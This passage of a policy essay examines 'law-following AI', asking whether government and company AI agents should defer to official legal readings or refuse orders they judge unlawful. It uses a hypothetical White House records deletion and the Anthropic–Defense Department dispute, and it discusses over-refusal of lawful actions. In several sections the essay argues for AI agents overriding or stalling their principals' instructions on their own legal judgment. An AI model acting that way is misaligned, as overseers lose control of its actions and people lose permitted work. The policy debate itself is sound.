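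Excessive refusal is harder to deal with. On the earlier assumptions, one model wrongly blocks 15 of the 150 lawful actions a day. Requiring a second model to approve each action too raises this to about 22 if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to about 28 if their errors are independent. A more independent second model stops more unlawful actions, but also more lawful ones. A company that loses enough business this way may switch the checks off.

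Agents that obey every rule could also change the rules' effects. O'Keefe and colleagues report that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that automated compliance could give rarely enforced rules an effect that legislators never intended. For example, if every agent treated every ban in a website's terms as binding law, website owners could make rules for the public that no legislature had approved. Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's post, expects site operators to overclaim any power the law gives them.

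Vermeule's objection applies here too, because impartiality is only one good and the company may reasonably give up some of it for speed or expertise. The company could keep the full procedure for actions that might seriously harm someone outside it, and let the agent proceed with a warning on minor ones. For actions in between, a named manager outside the department that benefits could overrule a refusal by giving written reasons, which an auditor would later read. These overrides would allow some of the lawful actions that the models block.

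## When the principal controls the official interpretation

A furniture maker that distrusts its agent's reading of the law can ask a manager outside the department that benefits from it. A president's staff often have nobody comparable to ask, because the president may benefit from a reading and also have the authority to make it binding on everyone who works for him.

Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), in February 2025. Section 7 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". No employee may present a contrary reading as the position of the United States, for example in a regulation or a lawsuit, unless the president authorises it or the attorney general does so in writing.

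Agencies already followed the Office of Legal Counsel by custom. The order made that custom a written rule and extended it to independent regulatory agencies. One of these, the Federal Election Commission, enforces campaign finance law against the president's party and its rivals. Democratic Party committees sued because they feared the president would dictate how the commission read that law. Judge Amir Ali dismissed the case in June 2025 because they had not shown that he was about to do so.

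The order does not mention AI. It applies to "employees" under a federal statute's definition, meaning people appointed to government jobs, so it does not bind an AI agent directly. But it does bind the officials who configure and instruct the agent, and they probably could not let it act on a reading of the law that they are forbidden to act on themselves.

### A question that O'Keefe and colleagues leave open

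Suppose the White House uses an AI agent to manage its files. On April 2, 2026, the day after the Office of Legal Counsel called the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional, an aide tells the agent to delete messages that the Act requires the White House to keep. The instruction is lawful under the official interpretation, which no court has yet ruled on.

*Law-Following AI* leaves open whether a law requiring government agents to refuse illegal orders would intrude too far on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

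Congress already limits what the government may buy and how officials may use it, which suggests that it could also set standards for AI agents. Someone who shares Scalia's view of executive power would reply that these standards differ from those limits because they give a machine a veto over the president's instructions. The president's lawyers could also declare the standards unconstitutional, and officials would then have to treat that opinion as controlling.

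O'Keefe and colleagues suggest one remedy that does not depend on the president's cooperation. Congress could make any official action by an AI agent void unless someone had shown, before the government deployed the agent, that it follows the law. A court could then refuse to enforce a fine or regulation issued by an untested agent, but it could not restore deleted messages.

### The case for following the official reading

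The argument for deference runs as follows.

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to a president who answers to voters.
2. A law should mean the same thing in every government office.
3. An AI agent's view of the law comes partly from the private company that trained it.
4. So an agent that disagrees with the president's lawyers should follow their reading, as an employee must.

Trump's order relies on the first two premises. Its opening section defends presidential control as a way to keep powerful officials accountable and to ensure "a unified and coherent execution of Federal law".

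Elections can't check legal interpretations that voters don't know about, such as the one in the secret 2002 interrogation memo. Members of Congress also answer to voters, so if they passed a law requiring agents to refuse illegal orders, an agent that refused such an order would have democratic backing too.

Uniformity is a better reason, because two people with identical claims could receive different answers if a thousand agents each interpreted a benefits rule for themselves. But a Supreme Court ruling would also create uniformity, and the agents might agree with one another anyway. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects developers to build most legal agents on a handful of base models, which could produce a "legal monoculture" that repeats the same errors everywhere. A mistake could therefore spread through the whole government whether it began in a model or in the Justice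 Department.

The third premise is the hardest to answer, since nobody elected the companies that train the models. This concern is one reason O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to follow the law rather than values a developer chooses. But a developer's choices also affect how an agent reads the law. Kolt points out that Anthropic's constitution for Claude credits several Claude models alongside five employees, and that the models often supplied the first draft. Claude therefore helped write rules that it also has to interpret.

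### Who decides which military uses are lawful

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, centred on the fear that a private company might overrule elected officials. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic, unlike other model-makers, refused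 this standard.

"All lawful uses" leaves open who decides whether a use is lawful. In practice, the department's lawyers would decide first, and Trump's order bars them from contradicting the president or the attorney general. The developer would probably never learn of the decision. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in its contracts, and the company could not directly see how the department used Claude. A developer that agrees to "all lawful uses" therefore accepts the government's reading of the law unless a court intervenes.

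The Pentagon argued that the two restrictions were unnecessary because legislation or military policy already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Anthropic argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Hegseth told the company that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly objected to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

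Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses even if they were lawful, rather than dispute what the law meant. A law-following agent would refuse only what it believed the law already forbade. The dispute is therefore better evidence of a company's values than of an agent's legal judgment, although either kind of refusal would obstruct a general equally.

The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin struck down the first designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. In September the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the second designation 2–1. The majority concluded that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic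 From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

If the September ruling stands, the department might be able to exclude a law-following agent because of the training that makes it refuse illegal orders. Even Judge Lin accepted that the department may choose its own supplier. One developer therefore cannot ensure that the government uses an agent that interprets the law independently, since the government can buy from a competitor. Congress would have to require every supplier to provide such an agent.

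### The case for letting the agent refuse

The opposing argument starts from the president's stake.

1. The president often gains from a particular reading of the law.
2. His lawyers' reading is then an interested one, even if they are sincere.
3. Courts never hear many of these questions.
4. Employees who refuse unlawful orders are part of the remaining check.
5. Agents that always accepted the official reading would remove that part.

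The records opinion illustrates the first two premises. On the third, O'Keefe and colleagues note that many rules binding the executive are "unlikely ever to come before a court". Often nobody can show the personal injury required to sue, as the Democratic committees found.

Even in court, the official reading may have an advantage. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the September ruling resolved ambiguity in the supply-chain statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Yet Hegseth had a stake in how he interpreted that statute, since he was deciding whether a company that had defied him counted as a "supply chain risk". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that he issued his formal determination four days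 after announcing the result. Seventeen former officials told the court that the rationales had come "after the fact", although the majority had found "ample support" for the designation.

O'Keefe and colleagues rely heavily on the fourth premise. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, although its extent is unclear. A leader who wanted to become a dictator would need the cooperation of many such people, some of whom might refuse. Most employees have careers to protect, so refusals are probably rare, but a few can be enough to constrain a leader, as Bush found over his surveillance programme in 2004.

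An agent's refusal would have a larger effect than a records clerk's. If a clerk refuses to delete messages, the White House has to find another clerk, and the story may get out. Ten thousand copies of one model would probably all delete the messages or all refuse. Obedient agents would remove a check, but agents that acted on their own reading of the law would be a far stronger check than the clerks ever were, which is a good reason to look for something between the two.

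### Between obedience and refusal

The agent could wait for a court to rule. That works for the White House messages, because keeping them on a server for a few more weeks does little harm. Judge Bates ruled seven weeks after the opinion came out. But waiting works only if somebody can sue, and no court ever decided whether the Libya campaign was lawful. An agent planning the air strikes would have waited indefinitely for a ruling, so its doubt would have ended the campaign.

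Predicting a court's decision would be quicker, but it makes little sense for a question that no court will hear. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that an agent making such a prediction should not count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to grant a pardon, since none of these makes an action legal. The limit on pardons matters especially for agents that work for the president, who can promise a pardon in advance.

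Someone outside the executive could answer the question. Federal courts do not give advisory opinions, so an agency could not ask a judge what the Records Act requires. Congress might still involve judges by requiring officials to get a judge's permission before certain acts, as they already do for search warrants. An office that works for Congress could answer more freely. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, already gives legal opinions on how agencies may spend money, but the executive branch does not treat them as binding. Congress also competes with the president for power, so its lawyers would have their own stake in the answer.

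Refusing only when the official reading is clearly untenable would interfere least with the president. This standard resembles the soldier's duty to disobey, which generally covers only plainly unlawful orders. But capable lawyers rarely write an untenable opinion. Even the records opinion, despite its gaps, included a response to the main precedent against it. The standard would therefore stop crude abuses but allow most sincere motivated reasoning.

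| Rule for the agent | White House messages, April 2026 | Libya air strikes after 60 days, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the official reading | Deletes them | Continues |
| Wait for a court | Keeps them until the May ruling | Stops, and no ruling comes |
| Refer the question outside the executive | Keeps them until it has an answer | Depends on what it may do in the meantime |
| Refuse only untenable readings | Probably deletes them | Probably continues |

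No single rule works well in both cases, so the agent's response should depend on the action. Waiting is sensible when the agent cannot undo the action and delay does little harm, as with deleting files. When delay could lead to deaths, the agent should probably follow the official reading unless that reading is untenable. In either case, the agent could report its disagreement to a congressional committee with the necessary security clearance. This would leave the president's decision in place while giving someone outside the executive a chance to object.

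### One judge and every agent

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that relying on the courts could let a single trial judge change how every law-following agent reads a law. A judge's unusual legal philosophy would then have much more influence than it does now, and a mistaken ruling would do more harm. People would also have more reason to pressure judges.

One proposal is to have a panel of trial judges, chosen at random from around the country, hear these disputes first. Congress already sends certain election cases to three-judge panels because such cases need an unusual degree of public acceptance.

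Random selection would also prevent a form of opinion shopping. Suppose one judge in ten holds an eccentric view of a statute. A litigant who can choose where to sue may find a judge who holds it. If a court draws three judges at random, the chance that at least two hold that view is about 3% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028).

A panel would not prevent mistakes that most judges share, and its ruling would still redirect every agent at once. Congress could keep a ruling from taking effect until an appeals court had reviewed it, but until then the agents would keep following the old reading, even if that reading was wrong.

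The same worry applies more strongly to the attorney general. Under Trump's order, the attorney general could redirect every agent in the executive branch by issuing one opinion, without a hearing, an opposing party or an appeal.

### States that read their own treaties

An international court can generally rule on a treaty dispute only if the states involved have consented, so each state usually decides for itself what it has promised. In 1985 Ronald Reagan's administration adopted a broader reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which would have let the United States test the space-based defences that Reagan wanted. The Soviet Union rejected this reading, as did Senator Sam Nunn after studying the record of the negotiations. Reagan kept to the narrower reading in practice, and Bill Clinton's administration formally returned to it in 1993.

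No court settled the question, but Reagan faced another government that read the same text with the opposite interest and could respond by building more missiles. As in Vermeule's amateur tennis, each side had a reason to keep the peace. A president interpreting a domestic statute has no such opponent unless somebody can sue.

*Treaty-Following AI*, a 2025 proposal that builds on O'Keefe's work, would use AI agents to make states' promises more credible. A state's agents would follow its instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty. The proposal considers two ways to handle interpretation. The agents could apply the default rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which start from the words' ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Or the states could write special rules of interpretation into the treaty and create an arbitral or judicial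 body.

Under the default rules alone, each state's agents would still interpret the treaty on that state's behalf. A government might train its agents, even unintentionally, to favour its own side. The other government could test for this bias by giving the agents disputed cases and swapping the two countries' names. An arbitral body comes closer to separating the interpreter from the party that benefits, because neither state would control the final answer. Its authority would last only as long as both states stayed in the treaty, and states can withdraw, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

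States might accept such a body because each gains when the other has to obey it. A president has less to gain from binding himself, so the initiative would have to come from Congress. Like a treaty, a statute on government agents could include its own rules of interpretation. For example, it could specify what agents should do when the president's lawyers depart from a Supreme Court decision, and name the panel that settles remaining disputes. The president could veto the statute, and his lawyers could later call it unconstitutional, so it would probably have to survive a court challenge before agencies reliably obeyed it.
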